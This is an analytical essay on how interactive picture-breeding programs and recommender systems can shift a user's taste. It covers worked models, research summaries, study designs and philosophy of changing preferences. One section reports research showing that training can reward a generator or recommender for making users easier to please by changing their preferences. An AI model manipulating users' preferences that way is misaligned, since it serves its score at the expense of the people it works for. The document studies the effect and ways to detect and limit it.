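Many generators produce some things more readily than others, as Stable Diffusion did when it drew financial managers mostly as white men. Suppose the program's mutations make each batch 0.2 points redder than the designer's choices alone would.

If her ideal stays at 10, the patterns settle where her choices exactly offset the bias of 0.2. Her choices move the patterns by 0.3 times the gap between their average and her ideal, so the gap settles at 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the patterns average about 9.33.

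If b is 0.1, the gap settles at 0.2/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5. Her ideal then follows the patterns by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points per generation, and the patterns get redder at the same rate, indefinitely. After 100 generations the bias has moved her taste by nearly 5 points, yet she is more satisfied than the selector with a fixed taste because her patterns are only half a point from her current ideal.

A taste may also tend to return to where it started. Suppose the designer's ideal moves 5% of the way back to 10 in each generation, on top of the other changes. The loop can then settle, with the patterns again 0.67 points from her ideal. In each generation, the patterns move her ideal 0.1 × 0.67 points away from 10, and the return moves it back by 0.05 times its total shift. These balance when the shift is about 1.33 points. The patterns are then 2 points from her original ideal, three times as far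 as with a fixed selector. If her ideal moved only 2.5% of the way back in each generation, its long-run shift would double.

The same pull also changes the first example, in which the generator had no bias. The loop can now settle only at her original ideal of 10, so she would eventually get exactly what she first wanted. But her ideal first falls to about 8 by generation 5 and recovers only to 8.5 by generation 15, when the patterns average 8.3. From then on, the remaining distance to 10 halves about every 19 generations. Since fatigue usually ends a search after 10 or 20 generations, she would probably stop while her ideal was still some way below 10.

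### Random errors that add up

Even a generator with no bias can produce batches that are redder or paler than they should be. Suppose the error in each batch is random, typically about 1 point, and equally likely in either direction. If the selector's preferences stay fixed, the patterns scatter around her ideal, and her later choices correct each error.

A movable selector's taste absorbs part of each error before her choices can correct it. An error of size e changes a·s + b·x by b·e, which moves the meeting point by b·e/(a + b), or a quarter of the error. Nothing moves the meeting point back, so these shifts accumulate. After n generations it has typically moved by 0.25 × √n points, which is 1 point after 16 generations and 2.5 after 100, and her taste moves with it. Two selectors who started with identical tastes could end up with different ones, both satisfied, even though the generator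 favoured neither result. A pull back to the original taste would keep this wandering within limits.

An accidental click has the same effect. If the designer's misclick in generation 6 makes the next batch 4 points redder, the meeting point moves 1 point towards red. Takagi treats a selector's fluctuations as noise because evolutionary search works well despite them. That reasoning therefore holds only if the selector's taste does not follow the candidates.

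### Interest that feeds on clicks

Researchers have published more detailed models of the same loop, mostly for recommenders. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give the user a separate interest score for each item, which can be any positive or negative number. The higher the score, the more likely the user is to click, and a score of 0 means a 50% chance. In their simulation, each showing of an item changes the score by a small amount δ:

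new interest = old interest + δ after a click, or old interest − δ if there is no click

When δ is positive, each click makes the next one more likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that interest in an item shown forever will go to plus or minus infinity, which they call degeneration, if two conditions hold. Each change in interest must be no larger than some fixed maximum. Interest must also rise on average by at least some minimum amount when it is already very high, and fall on average by at least that amount when it is very low.

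They also analyse a simpler rule that doesn't always lead to runaway interest:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + a constant

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at its balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles. The gap between the designer and an unbiased generator closes because it follows this rule with k = −0.4.

In the main simulation, each of five recommenders picked 5 items out of 100 at every step, for 5,000 steps. Four of them soon narrowed both what they showed and what the user liked to the same few items. The fifth picked items at random and also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. The simulation drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowered interest. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their rule pushes interest in that half back towards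 zero, as boredom might.

Runaway interest may not matter in an evening of picture breeding. Even with the largest δ, 15 clicks in a row would raise interest by only 0.15, which would take the chance of a click from 50% to about 54%. Jiang and colleagues also found that steadily adding new items can prevent degeneration, because no item then appears too often, and picture breeding adds new items in every generation. However, their model treats items as unrelated. If the designer likes dense red patterns in general, each new one effectively shows the same item again.

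### A taste that stays ahead of its estimate

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, let a reaction to one item affect the recommender's predictions for similar ones. The recommender scores each item for a user as in Carroll and colleagues' method, then converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. The model then defines the user's real chance of liking it as

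real chance = predicted chance + drift

The drift has the same sign as the item's score. For example, if the user's sensitivity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 gives a predicted chance of 62% and a real chance of 79%. The recommender observes the user's reactions and raises its estimate, which also raises the user's real liking because that liking depends on the estimate.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, where every score is zero. From any other starting point, the estimated preferences get stronger at every step. The drift becomes very small once scores are extreme, because the researchers assume that people with firm opinions hardly change them. They leave open how fast preferences grow.

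The result follows closely from the paper's definition of taste, which makes the user's real taste always a little more extreme than the recommender's estimate, so the estimate can never match it. In the designer's case, her ideal would move further towards red whenever the patterns got redder. Facebook, where three of the four researchers worked, says in its summary (2021) that amplification happens "for certain user behaviors".

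One of their simulations suggests how a rare kind of pattern could come to dominate a search. Even when only 0.1% of items belonged to a rare type, users who initially leaned towards that type saw more and more of it, because more common items with similar features led them to it. Moderately red patterns could likewise lead the designer to dense red ones, even if her program rarely made the dense ones at first.

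Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of recommended videos over a week, and showed about 37,000 of them less of it for three weeks. These users interacted with videos up to 2% more than a similar group whose recommendations stayed the same. The experiment measured what people saw and did, not whether their taste had changed. But if they had come to prefer such videos, one might expect them to interact less when they saw fewer.

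### A taste that follows what it already likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste p and an item q as arrows of length 1. How much the user likes the item is p · q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each showing,

new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

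where η is how easily the user changes. An item she likes draws her taste towards it, and an item she dislikes pushes it away. In the worked model, by contrast, the designer's taste moves even towards patterns she dislikes. If Dean and Morgenstern are closer to the truth, a first screen full of patterns she can't stand would make her want them less.

Each showing of the same item lengthens the part of p that points along q by a factor of 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged, so after rescaling, p moves closer to the line through q. If the user likes the item at all, she will end up liking it as much as possible, and if she starts out mildly disliking it, she will end up disliking it as much as possible. With η at 0.1, for example, a liking of 0.1 grows to 0.39 after 15 showings and 0.90 after 32.

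A recommender can therefore earn high ratings while learning almost nothing about its users. It only has to find something each person mildly likes and keep showing it. If there are fewer items than users and each person keeps getting the item nearest their tastes, people's tastes also become more alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. The same could happen when many selectors share one generator with a limited range.

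Dean and Morgenstern then set a different goal of keeping a user's taste near its starting point. Always showing her the closest available item fails because her taste still moves to that item. A random mixture can work better. If her taste lies midway between two similar items, showing each half the time makes their effects roughly cancel. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mixture holds her taste nearly still if the right items are available and she becomes less easily influenced over time. If she stays equally easy to influence, her taste keeps fluctuating.

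The recommender must also know her original taste to choose the mixture. It can in principle infer that taste from her reactions, but Dean and Morgenstern leave a practical method for noisy reactions to future work. The users in their model also do not move back toward an earlier taste when the recommendations stop.

These models all include a rule for how tastes change. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead simulates users who choose by their own preferences from lists based on what similar users have consumed.

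### How a generator can gain from changing the selector

In the worked model, the generator's bias is an accident, but training can also reward a generator for changing the selector. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. A system trained on human approval can likewise score higher by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

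Suppose a generator makes mediocre pale patterns, which the designer scores 7, and excellent red ones, which she would score 9 once she liked red. Getting her to like red takes three rounds of patterns that she scores 5. Pale patterns score higher in a single round, but over 15 rounds they total 15 × 7 = 105 points, while switching her to red totals 3 × 5 + 12 × 9 = 123. The switch gives a higher total in any search longer than six rounds. Training on the total score favours whatever behaviour raises it, even if the generator intends nothing.

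Training on one round at a time should hide this incentive, but Krueger and colleagues show that it can come back. In one test, programs repeatedly chose whether to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting earned half a point more immediately but lowered the next reward by one point. Cooperating was therefore like using a round to change the designer's taste. The researchers trained the programs only on immediate reward, which favors defecting, and with a standard learning method the programs almost always defected.

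Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs in large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learned only from its immediate rewards. Programs that had cooperated earlier could have higher rewards when copying happened, so their behaviour spread. Q-learning, another method, produced persistent cooperation in 10 of 30 runs without any copying, but only from a specially chosen starting point.

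The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in that type. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way shifted interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers also tried moving programs between copies of the environment, so that each one missed the later benefits of its own actions. This nearly eliminated cooperation in the simple test but did not help in the news simulation.

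A company could recreate this second layer of training by accident. Suppose it trains several image generators on single-round ratings, then releases the one whose users are most satisfied after a whole session. That comparison favors any generator that happens to make people easier to please. If dissatisfied users leave before the end, it also favors generators that drive them away.

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that short-sighted systems can cause unwanted shifts even without this incentive. Krueger and colleagues don't want to give a system an incentive to preserve people's preferences either, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

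### Which numbers come from people

The worked model needs several numbers, and some are much easier to measure than others.

| Quantity | What researchers can measure or have measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the candidates follow the selector (a) | Its value for a given generator, using a simulated selector with a fixed target | How well a real person's choices steer the generator |
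| The generator's bias and random errors | Where its output goes when a program picks the parents at random | Little, if the test covers the range that the search will visit |
| How fast the selector's taste follows the candidates (b) | Changes in liking after a choice or a few exposures | How much carries over to new variants and builds up over rounds |
| The pull back to the original taste | That some effects of exposure, such as visual aftereffects, tend to fade | How fast a taste for bred pictures returns, and whether it returns fully |
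| Random error in the selector's judgements | Retest noise in ratings of research ideas and in choices between kidney patients | Its size for bred pictures |

The published models don't fill these gaps. Jiang and colleagues chose a maximum step of 0.01, Kalimeris and colleagues tried sensitivities from 0.2 to 0.8, and Krueger and colleagues set the rate at which interests change to 0.003. These numbers have different units, and none came from measuring how anyone's taste changed. Kalimeris and colleagues used real film and song ratings for their simulated users' starting preferences, but they assumed how those preferences would drift.

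*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer. It uses behavioural data to set the parameters of a model of news consumption, and tests the model's predictions with people. In the model, when extreme users consume extreme content, that content becomes more visible to less extreme users, who then tend to consume it too. However, the model describes what people consume rather than what they like.

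The gains from a single choice, about a tenth of a point for holiday destinations and perhaps half a point for faces, give a very rough estimate of b. If the chosen item started 3 points short of a person's ideal and the rating scales were comparable, b would be between about 0.03 and 0.17. If a is still 0.3, the designer and her patterns would meet between 9 and 6.4, so her taste would move by 1 to 3.6 points. The true figure could easily lie outside this range, because people rated the same item soon after a single choice, and the 3-point starting distance is a guess.

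These experiments don't support even a rough estimate of the pull back to the designer's original taste. In the model, the strength of this pull determines whether a biased generator can shift her taste by only a point or two, or can keep shifting it for as long as she chooses among its candidates.

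## Running a search so that drift can be detected and limited

A selector who wants to know how far her taste moves has to measure it in her own search. This takes planning, because she has to make the most useful judgements before the search starts.

### Six steps for a single search

The designer with the book jacket could proceed like this:

1. She fixes a *reference set*, a collection of items that the search can't alter. It might contain 160 patterns from across the generator's range, with 32 of them, picked at random, set aside unseen. Random patterns may look nothing like the product of fifteen rounds of breeding, so a colleague should breed some of the set in advance. If her scores for these patterns rise, better candidates can't be the reason, because the patterns haven't changed.

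2. She rates the other 128 patterns twice, a few days apart, to measure her retest noise.

3. She starts the search, and every third generation she scores the whole screen as well as picking from it. The program hides one or two reference patterns on those screens. If she picks one, the program records it but breeds from her next choice, so that the reference set doesn't enter the family tree. Hidden items make it less likely that she answers differently because she knows she is being tested. They also help to date a change, for example to the rounds just after a misclick.

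4. The program saves every candidate, including the ones she passed over, and shows her no predicted scores. The saved losers show whether good red patterns were available before she started picking them.

5. The next day, the program shows her the first few screens again, shuffled and without any mark on her earlier picks. If she now takes a red pattern that she passed over in generation 2, its absence can't explain the change. The missing labels matter because people tend to like things more when they believe they chose them.

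6. She rates the reference set again after a delay about as long as the one between her two baselines, and once more a month later. By then tiredness, a good mood and visual aftereffects should have passed. If she had only wanted a change from pale patterns, that should have passed too.

She might recognise the old screens in step 5. In *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, some participants watched replays of number sequences they had sampled themselves, and none reported noticing, though the researchers asked only informally. Pictures are probably easier to remember than streams of numbers, so a longer gap would be safer.

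The reference patterns also become familiar, which is a harder problem. By the first retest she has seen most of them three times and the hidden ones four times, and under Zajonc's logarithmic rule the first few showings have the most effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one research idea because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, and they could not rule out familiarity as a cause of its higher score.

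The designer set the 32 unseen patterns aside at random, so they should be about as appealing on average as the ones she rated. If at the retest she gives the familiar red patterns an average of 7.0 and the unseen red ones 6.8, familiarity with the individual patterns accounts for roughly 0.2 points, and any further rise in her ratings of red patterns extends to ones she had never seen. With so few patterns, a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance, but a large one would be a warning that familiarity is raising her ratings.

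Replacing each reference pattern with a close look-alike at the retest is less reliable, because two pictures can match in content and still appeal quite differently to the same person. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* compared how people ranked paintings with how they ranked photographs of matching content. On a scale where 4 meant the same ranking and 0 meant the greatest possible change, consistency in the first session averaged 1.99 for landscapes and 1.57 for portraits.

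### Separating choosing from looking and waiting

The six steps can show that the designer's ratings changed, but not why. To find out why, researchers need to compare the designer with people who went through part of the same experience. One such person is a *yoked control*, a participant who sees exactly the candidates that another person's search produced but doesn't choose among them.

Researchers already use this method outside picture breeding. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people read descriptions of 70 images, half of them negative, and decided whether to see each image or a blurred version. Other participants were given a partner's decisions instead of making their own. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* gave some students the sequence of problems picked by another student, matched to them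 on pretest score.

A version for picture breeding could put people in groups of three and assign their roles at random. One person runs a search, the second watches that search at the same pace, and the third does neither. All three rate the same reference items at the same times. In an invented example, the results for items resembling the search's output are:

| Group | What they did between ratings | Average rise |
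|---|---|---|
| Selectors | Looked and chose | 0.9 |
| Yoked controls | Only looked | 0.6 |
| Waiting group | Neither | 0.2 |

Choosing then accounts for 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points, and exposure accounts for 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The remaining 0.2 comes from retesting and anything else that affected everyone, such as a sudden fashion for red book covers.

This subtraction assumes that the three effects are additive, and they might not be. If choosing makes people look more carefully, exposure affects selectors more strongly than yoked controls, and some of the 0.3 comes from that difference. That part would still be an effect of letting people choose, but it wouldn't show that choosing something makes people like it.

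Comparing choosers with yoked controls also assumes that the controls don't choose. Someone watching a grid of patterns may well pick a favourite in her head, which would make the effect of choosing look too small. A neutral task, such as pressing a key whenever a pattern repeats, might keep her attention on the screen without involving her preferences.

The candidates must also suit both partners equally well, which is harder to arrange because the search adapts to the selector's taste and not to the yoked control's. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* points out that material adapted to one person may suit her partner equally well if their needs are the same. More often it will suit the partner less. If people change as they do in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the same candidates would make the selector like them more and a partner who disliked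 them like them even less, even if choosing had no effect. Researchers could check this by comparing selectors only with partners who had similar baseline ratings.

The researchers should decide which reference items "resemble the output" by measuring their similarity to the selector's final pattern, without looking at anyone's ratings. If they used only items with middling baseline scores, the flaw that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiments could falsely raise the selectors' scores. The other two groups wouldn't show the same rise because their tastes didn't guide the search, so even after the subtraction, the researchers would mistake the selectors' rise for an effect of choosing.

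### How many people it takes

A small shift is hard to distinguish from chance. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, explains that for people measured twice, the effect size that matters is d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

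n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives 7.84/0.04 = 196, or about 200 people. The control idea in Zhang and colleagues' study shifted by 0.198 standard deviations. With 63 people, a true shift of that size would be statistically significant only about a third of the time.

Those 200 people would be enough only to show whether one group's ratings had changed. Comparing two groups takes twice as many people in each, because both averages contain random error. If the changes in the invented example have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 0.3-point effect of choosing is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 390 selectors and 390 yoked controls. Detecting the combined 0.7-point effect of choosing and exposure takes about 72 people in each of the selector and waiting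 groups. A study therefore needs far fewer people to find out whether searches shift people's taste than to find out which part of the search does it.

Brysbaert calculated the sample size for a similar three-group design, in which the middle group falls 0.2 standard deviations from each of the others. Detecting every difference reliably takes 580 people per group, or 1,740 in all. Having each person rate more items can reduce the number of people needed, because random errors partly cancel. If this cut the standard deviation of the changes from 1.5 points to 1, comparing selectors with yoked controls would take about 175 people per group.

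A study that finds no significant shift hasn't shown that there is none. For a single group measured twice, Brysbaert recommends 215 people to establish that any shift lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. Small pilot studies are little help in planning a test to detect a shift or to show that any shift is this small, because their estimates are very imprecise.

### What one selector can learn alone

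Even without 390 colleagues, the designer can learn whether her own ratings moved by more than their usual noise. With 16 red and 16 pale reference patterns, the red ones have to gain about 1 point more than the pale ones before she can rule out chance. If the search had raised her liking for red by 0.7 points and left pale unchanged, she would see a gain that large only about three times in ten. With 64 of each, the threshold falls to about half a point, and she would detect the shift about eight times in ten. Her reference set should therefore be this large, and the 128 quick ratings would take perhaps ten minutes.

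These figures assume that the errors in her ratings are independent. If she happens to be in the mood for red on the day of the retest, she rates all 64 red patterns higher. The second retest a month later helps correct for this in a way that adding patterns can't.

She can't learn how much of the change came from choosing, because she can't see how her preferences would have changed if she had only watched. Results from a large group wouldn't settle this either, because if choosing adds 0.3 points on average, it might add nothing for her and a full point for someone else. Tucker-Drob (2011) notes that psychologists have well-established ways to keep bias out of estimates of an average effect, but much less work deals with bias in estimates of how the effect differs between people.

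A selector could experiment on herself by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to breed patterns or watch a recording of a stranger's search. She would use a different family of patterns each time, so that one evening's effect doesn't carry over to the next, and rate 64 patterns from that family and 64 from outside it before and after each session. To detect an effect of 0.3 points, she would need about eleven evenings of each kind, and more if the effect varies between families. That might be worthwhile for someone who uses such programs for a living, but hardly for someone designing a single book jacket.

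### Ways to limit drift

Many selectors will care more about limiting drift than measuring it. They can try several methods, but the simple model in which the patterns and the designer's taste meet partway suggests that some could backfire. In that model, the designer starts out wanting patterns at 10 on a scale from dense red to pale, the first batch averages 0, and the patterns and her taste meet at 7.5.

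*Written criteria* take the least effort. But stated priorities only weakly predicted choices in the PRISM data, so only checkable criteria, such as "the title must be readable from two metres", are likely to restrain the designer much. If she enforced a full description of the pattern in every round, she would lose much of the benefit of searching. Dawkins had hoped for willows and cedars, and a program that enforced his list would have discarded the first insect. Woolley and Stanley likewise failed to breed a skull by rewarding candidates for resembling it. It seems better to apply the criteria only to the finalists.

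*Unrelated fresh candidates* keep alternatives in view, and in Jiang and colleagues' simulations they could prevent runaway interest. However, fresh candidates from the same generator share its tendencies. Suppose a fifth of each screen in the simple model consists of newcomers that average 0, like the first batch. After 15 generations, the designer's ideal has fallen to about 6.1, compared with about 7.5 without newcomers. If the newcomers averaged 10, they would instead pull her ideal back towards her original taste. She should therefore take them from a wide range of sources, perhaps including patterns she liked at the baseline. Each newcomer also takes a place that could have gone to a refinement of her favourite, and most will be worse than what she already has.

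*Several independent starts* are better at detecting drift than limiting it. If three searches from different first batches all end in dense red, she has some reason to think she wanted dense red anyway, provided the generator doesn't favour it. If they end in three different places, the starting points mattered. But her taste carries over from one search to the next. In the simple model, a second search that also starts at 0 takes her ideal from 7.5 to about 5.6, and a third takes it to 4.2. Starting from opposite sides, or having different people run the searches, avoids this build-up. Short searches also explore less deeply, so three searches of five generations each might find nothing good.

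*Breaks* let boredom and visual aftereffects fade, and they may let some of a newly acquired taste fade too. The choice experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of how long recovery takes. Breaks have few drawbacks beyond lost time and momentum, but they are easy to spoil by continuing the exposure, for instance by using the current favourite as a desktop background.

A second selector who has not seen the search can judge the result without having drifted. But people disagree about pictures even when nobody has drifted. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average correlation between one participant's beauty ratings and another's was 0.40, and for 80% of people the average fell between 0.2 and 0.5. If a friend dislikes the final pattern, it is most likely because he has different taste.

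The friend is more useful if he also rates the reference set before and after the search. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* had people rate 330 recordings in two sessions, to compare how well they agreed with themselves and with one another. When people agree with themselves but not with others, that suggests private taste rather than careless rating. Suppose the designer and the friend each rate the set twice before the search, and each person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8. After the search, the friend's ratings still correlate with his baseline at 0.8, but the designer's correlate with hers at only 0.5. That suggests her taste changed, though it could also mean that she rated carelessly that day.

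Giving the friend a veto can make the chosen results less original. Community ratings on Picbreeder hardly favoured pictures with longer histories, so an outsider may reject the unusual result that made the search worth running.

Running *fewer generations* does little to limit drift in the simple model, because most of the shift comes early. If the designer stops after five generations, her ideal has already moved 2.3 of the eventual 2.5 points, and the patterns have reached only 6.9. Judged by her original taste, they are worse than the patterns at 7.5 she would get by continuing. Stopping early helps more when the generator has a steady bias, because then her taste keeps moving for as long as she goes on.

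A better first batch would do more to limit the drift in her taste. If the program began with patterns she had rated highly at the baseline, averaging 6 instead of 0, her taste and the patterns would meet at 9, and her taste would move by only 1 point. But a search that starts close to what she already likes is less likely to show her something she hadn't imagined.

### Resisting drift and following it

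All these methods try to keep the selector near her original taste. Other researchers instead want the program to keep up when preferences change. Their methods treat old choices as out of date, whereas someone worried about drift would treat them as evidence of what the selector wanted before the program influenced her.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed such a method for language models. Companies often train these models on pairs of answers, with a record of which one people preferred. A common technique, *direct preference optimisation*, adjusts the model so that the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, compared with an earlier version of the model. It computes

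h = τ × [log(new/old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new/old probability of the rejected answer)]

where τ is a constant that sets the scale. Training then minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all pairs, where σ turns h into a number between 0 and 1. The sum is small when the model has moved clearly towards the preferred answers. Every pair counts equally, whether someone judged it yesterday or three years ago.

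*Non-stationary direct preference optimisation* multiplies each pair's term by a weight that shrinks with age:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the time of the choice, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent choices have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, as in several of Son and colleagues' experiments, a choice loses half its weight after about 14 time steps and keeps about 8% of it after 50.

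The tests simulated changes in preferences over 100 time steps. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for the unweighted methods. When preferences switched suddenly and recently, the gap could reach 20%. When preferences did not change, the weighted method did as well as the ordinary one.

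Son and colleagues attribute changes in preferences to outside causes, such as new information or cultural trends, and they treat present preferences as the ones that matter most. That is reasonable if a society's opinions have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. In their tests, the old and new preferences were fixed in advance, so the model could not affect them.

*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani and colleagues, 2024) examines preferences that change during the search. A program optimises several objectives at once, such as cost and speed, and a simulated decision-maker ranks five solutions at each of nine interactions. At the third interaction, the researchers change which objectives matter to the decision-maker, by an amount they control. The program then either keeps all the earlier rankings, uses only the latest ones, or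 discards the old ones when it detects a change. It detects a change when the latest rankings seem to depend on an objective it isn't optimising.

Using only the latest rankings always gave the worst results, presumably because five solutions contain little information. Discarding old rankings after a detected change gave the best final solutions, and its advantage was clearest when preferences changed a lot. Shavarani and colleagues say that decision-makers often change their preferences because they learn from the solutions they see. But their simulated decision-maker's preferences change at the third interaction whatever the program shows, so the experiment doesn't test changes that the program causes.

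They also describe a difficulty that arises when all the solutions on offer have the same value for some objective. The rankings then no longer depend on that objective, and the program may treat it as something the decision-maker has stopped caring about. They reduced this problem by adding a little random noise to the values. A similar problem arises once every pattern on the designer's screen is red, because her picks can't show whether she still prefers pale ones. A program that relied only on recent picks could lose track of her original preference even if she still held it.

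Both methods could therefore help a system follow a shift that it caused. With the generator that is biased 0.2 points towards red, the designer's taste and the patterns drift indefinitely if the program aims at her current taste. The drift stops after about 1.3 points if the program aims halfway between her current and original tastes, and after about 0.7 points if it aims only at her original taste. In both of these cases she ends up completely satisfied with the patterns, so limiting the drift does not reduce her satisfaction in this model.

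Serving the preferences a person started with can leave that person worse off. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wants at the start. If Charlie approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this effect "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. The penalty they proposed for recommenders gives weight to both current and earlier preferences, so it is a compromise similar to aiming halfway between them.

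Before a program discards the designer's early choices, it should check whether her ratings of the reference set have changed. If she still rates the red and pale reference patterns as she did before, her picks probably changed because the candidates did, and the old choices are still good evidence of her taste. If her ratings have changed and stay changed after a break, she has to decide which taste the program should follow. Keeping the old choices, with their dates, allows her to choose either one.

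## Deciding whether a changed preference is learning or loss of control

Suppose Ruth wants a calm picture for her bedroom wall. Before breeding one, she rates a reference set, giving 8 out of 10 to a pale seascape and 3 to a harsh picture of black rocks under a white glare. Fifteen generations later, she stops on a harsh picture much like the rocks. After a month's break, she rates the same pictures again and gives the rocks 9 and the seascape 5. Both changes are larger than the usual noise in her ratings, so her taste has drifted. She still has to decide whether to hang the picture she bred and whether the search served her well.

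### The claim of the earlier taste

Ruth's original wish defined the task, and it's her only judgement that the search can't have influenced. If she had hired a decorator to make the room restful and he had talked her into black walls, her liking them wouldn't show that he had done what she asked.

But wishes seem to stop counting once people abandon them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) quotes Richard Hare's example of a classical scholar who is offered the chance to drive trains, which he wanted to do as a small boy. It's hard to see why the boy's wish should count now. Richard Brandt, another philosopher, thought it would be strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Ruth will have to live with the picture, and she no longer wants the calm one.

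Pettigrew replies that past wishes can still matter. He imagines Blandine, who for years gave up time with friends to practise music and study so that she could support herself in a band. She then loses interest in music and wins a university place in physics, partly because of that work. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what her earlier self wanted, because she is benefiting from its sacrifices. By this reasoning, Ruth's earlier self has only a weak claim, since it gave up little more than an evening.

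Sometimes a person still holds their earlier values but doesn't act on them. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. He thinks Bill still holds his old values but terror is stopping him from acting on them. Brenda is an atheist who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, goes back each day to see it, and finds God. When she calls for a priest after a car accident on the way home, she is acting on values she now holds. If Ruth had liked the harsh picture only in the excitement of the search, she would be like Bill. She still likes it a month later, so she is more like Brenda. Few people would dismiss Brenda's change just because it came from looking at the same sculpture repeatedly.

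### The claim of the later taste

Ruth now knows far more about what the program can make than she did when she asked for something calm. If Plott is right about discovered preferences, she may also know more about her own taste. Carroll and colleagues give a similar reason for judging outcomes by a person's final preferences: people generally refine what they want over time.

But any process that makes people like its results will pass this test. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

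Pettigrew finds two mistakes in this kind of reasoning. It ignores what the person wants at the time of the decision, and it makes the wrong comparison afterwards. He illustrates the second mistake with a choice between two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, but you are served the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though you hate the ice cream slightly less, and you are served the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet with either menu, but the first is clearly better because you will love what you eat.

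In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) similarly argues that when you choose between two lives, how you would feel about one while leading the other is irrelevant to what you should do. If Ruth had known at the start how the search would change her, she should have compared the 9 she would give the harsh picture with how much she would have enjoyed a calm one if her taste had stayed the same, which was 8. The 5 she would give the calm picture after her taste changed shouldn't have counted.

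A defender of the later taste can reply that a change in taste doesn't always favour the work that produced it. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh knows that writing her novel will raise her literary standards so much that she will no longer think the novel good enough. If Ruth's search had left her dissatisfied with her final picture, it would be hard to argue that the program had merely drawn her taste towards its output. But she was delighted with the picture, which could be the result of either learning or influence.

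### Giving both some weight

Pettigrew's own view is that neither the earlier nor the later self decides alone. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are that person's selves at different times. When she makes a decision, she should use her current beliefs but average the values of her past, present and future selves. In a simplified version with two selves, the value of ending up with a picture is

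w × earlier liking + (1 − w) × later liking

where w is the weight of the earlier self. If Ruth could have foreseen everything at the start, the harsh picture would have been worth 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w. A good calm picture would have been worth 8, assuming that her taste stayed the same. The harsh one is better only if w is less than 1/6.

After the search, Ruth's later self would give a calm picture only 5, so it is worth 8w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 3w. The harsh picture is now better if w is less than 4/9. If w is 0.3, Ruth had good reason to avoid the harsh route at the start, but she has good reason to hang the harsh picture now that her taste has changed. This calculation also assumes that a 9 from the later Ruth means the same as a 9 from the earlier one.

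*Choosing for Changing Selves* doesn't fix the weights, and in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the theory therefore gives little practical guidance. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, so Ruth could justify either picture. Pettigrew does say which weights are reasonable, favouring selves who share the current self's memories and values. But this would make Ruth's weights change along with her taste. At the start, the future self who loves harsh pictures would count for less because its values were so different from hers, and now the past self who loved calm ones would count for less for the same reason.

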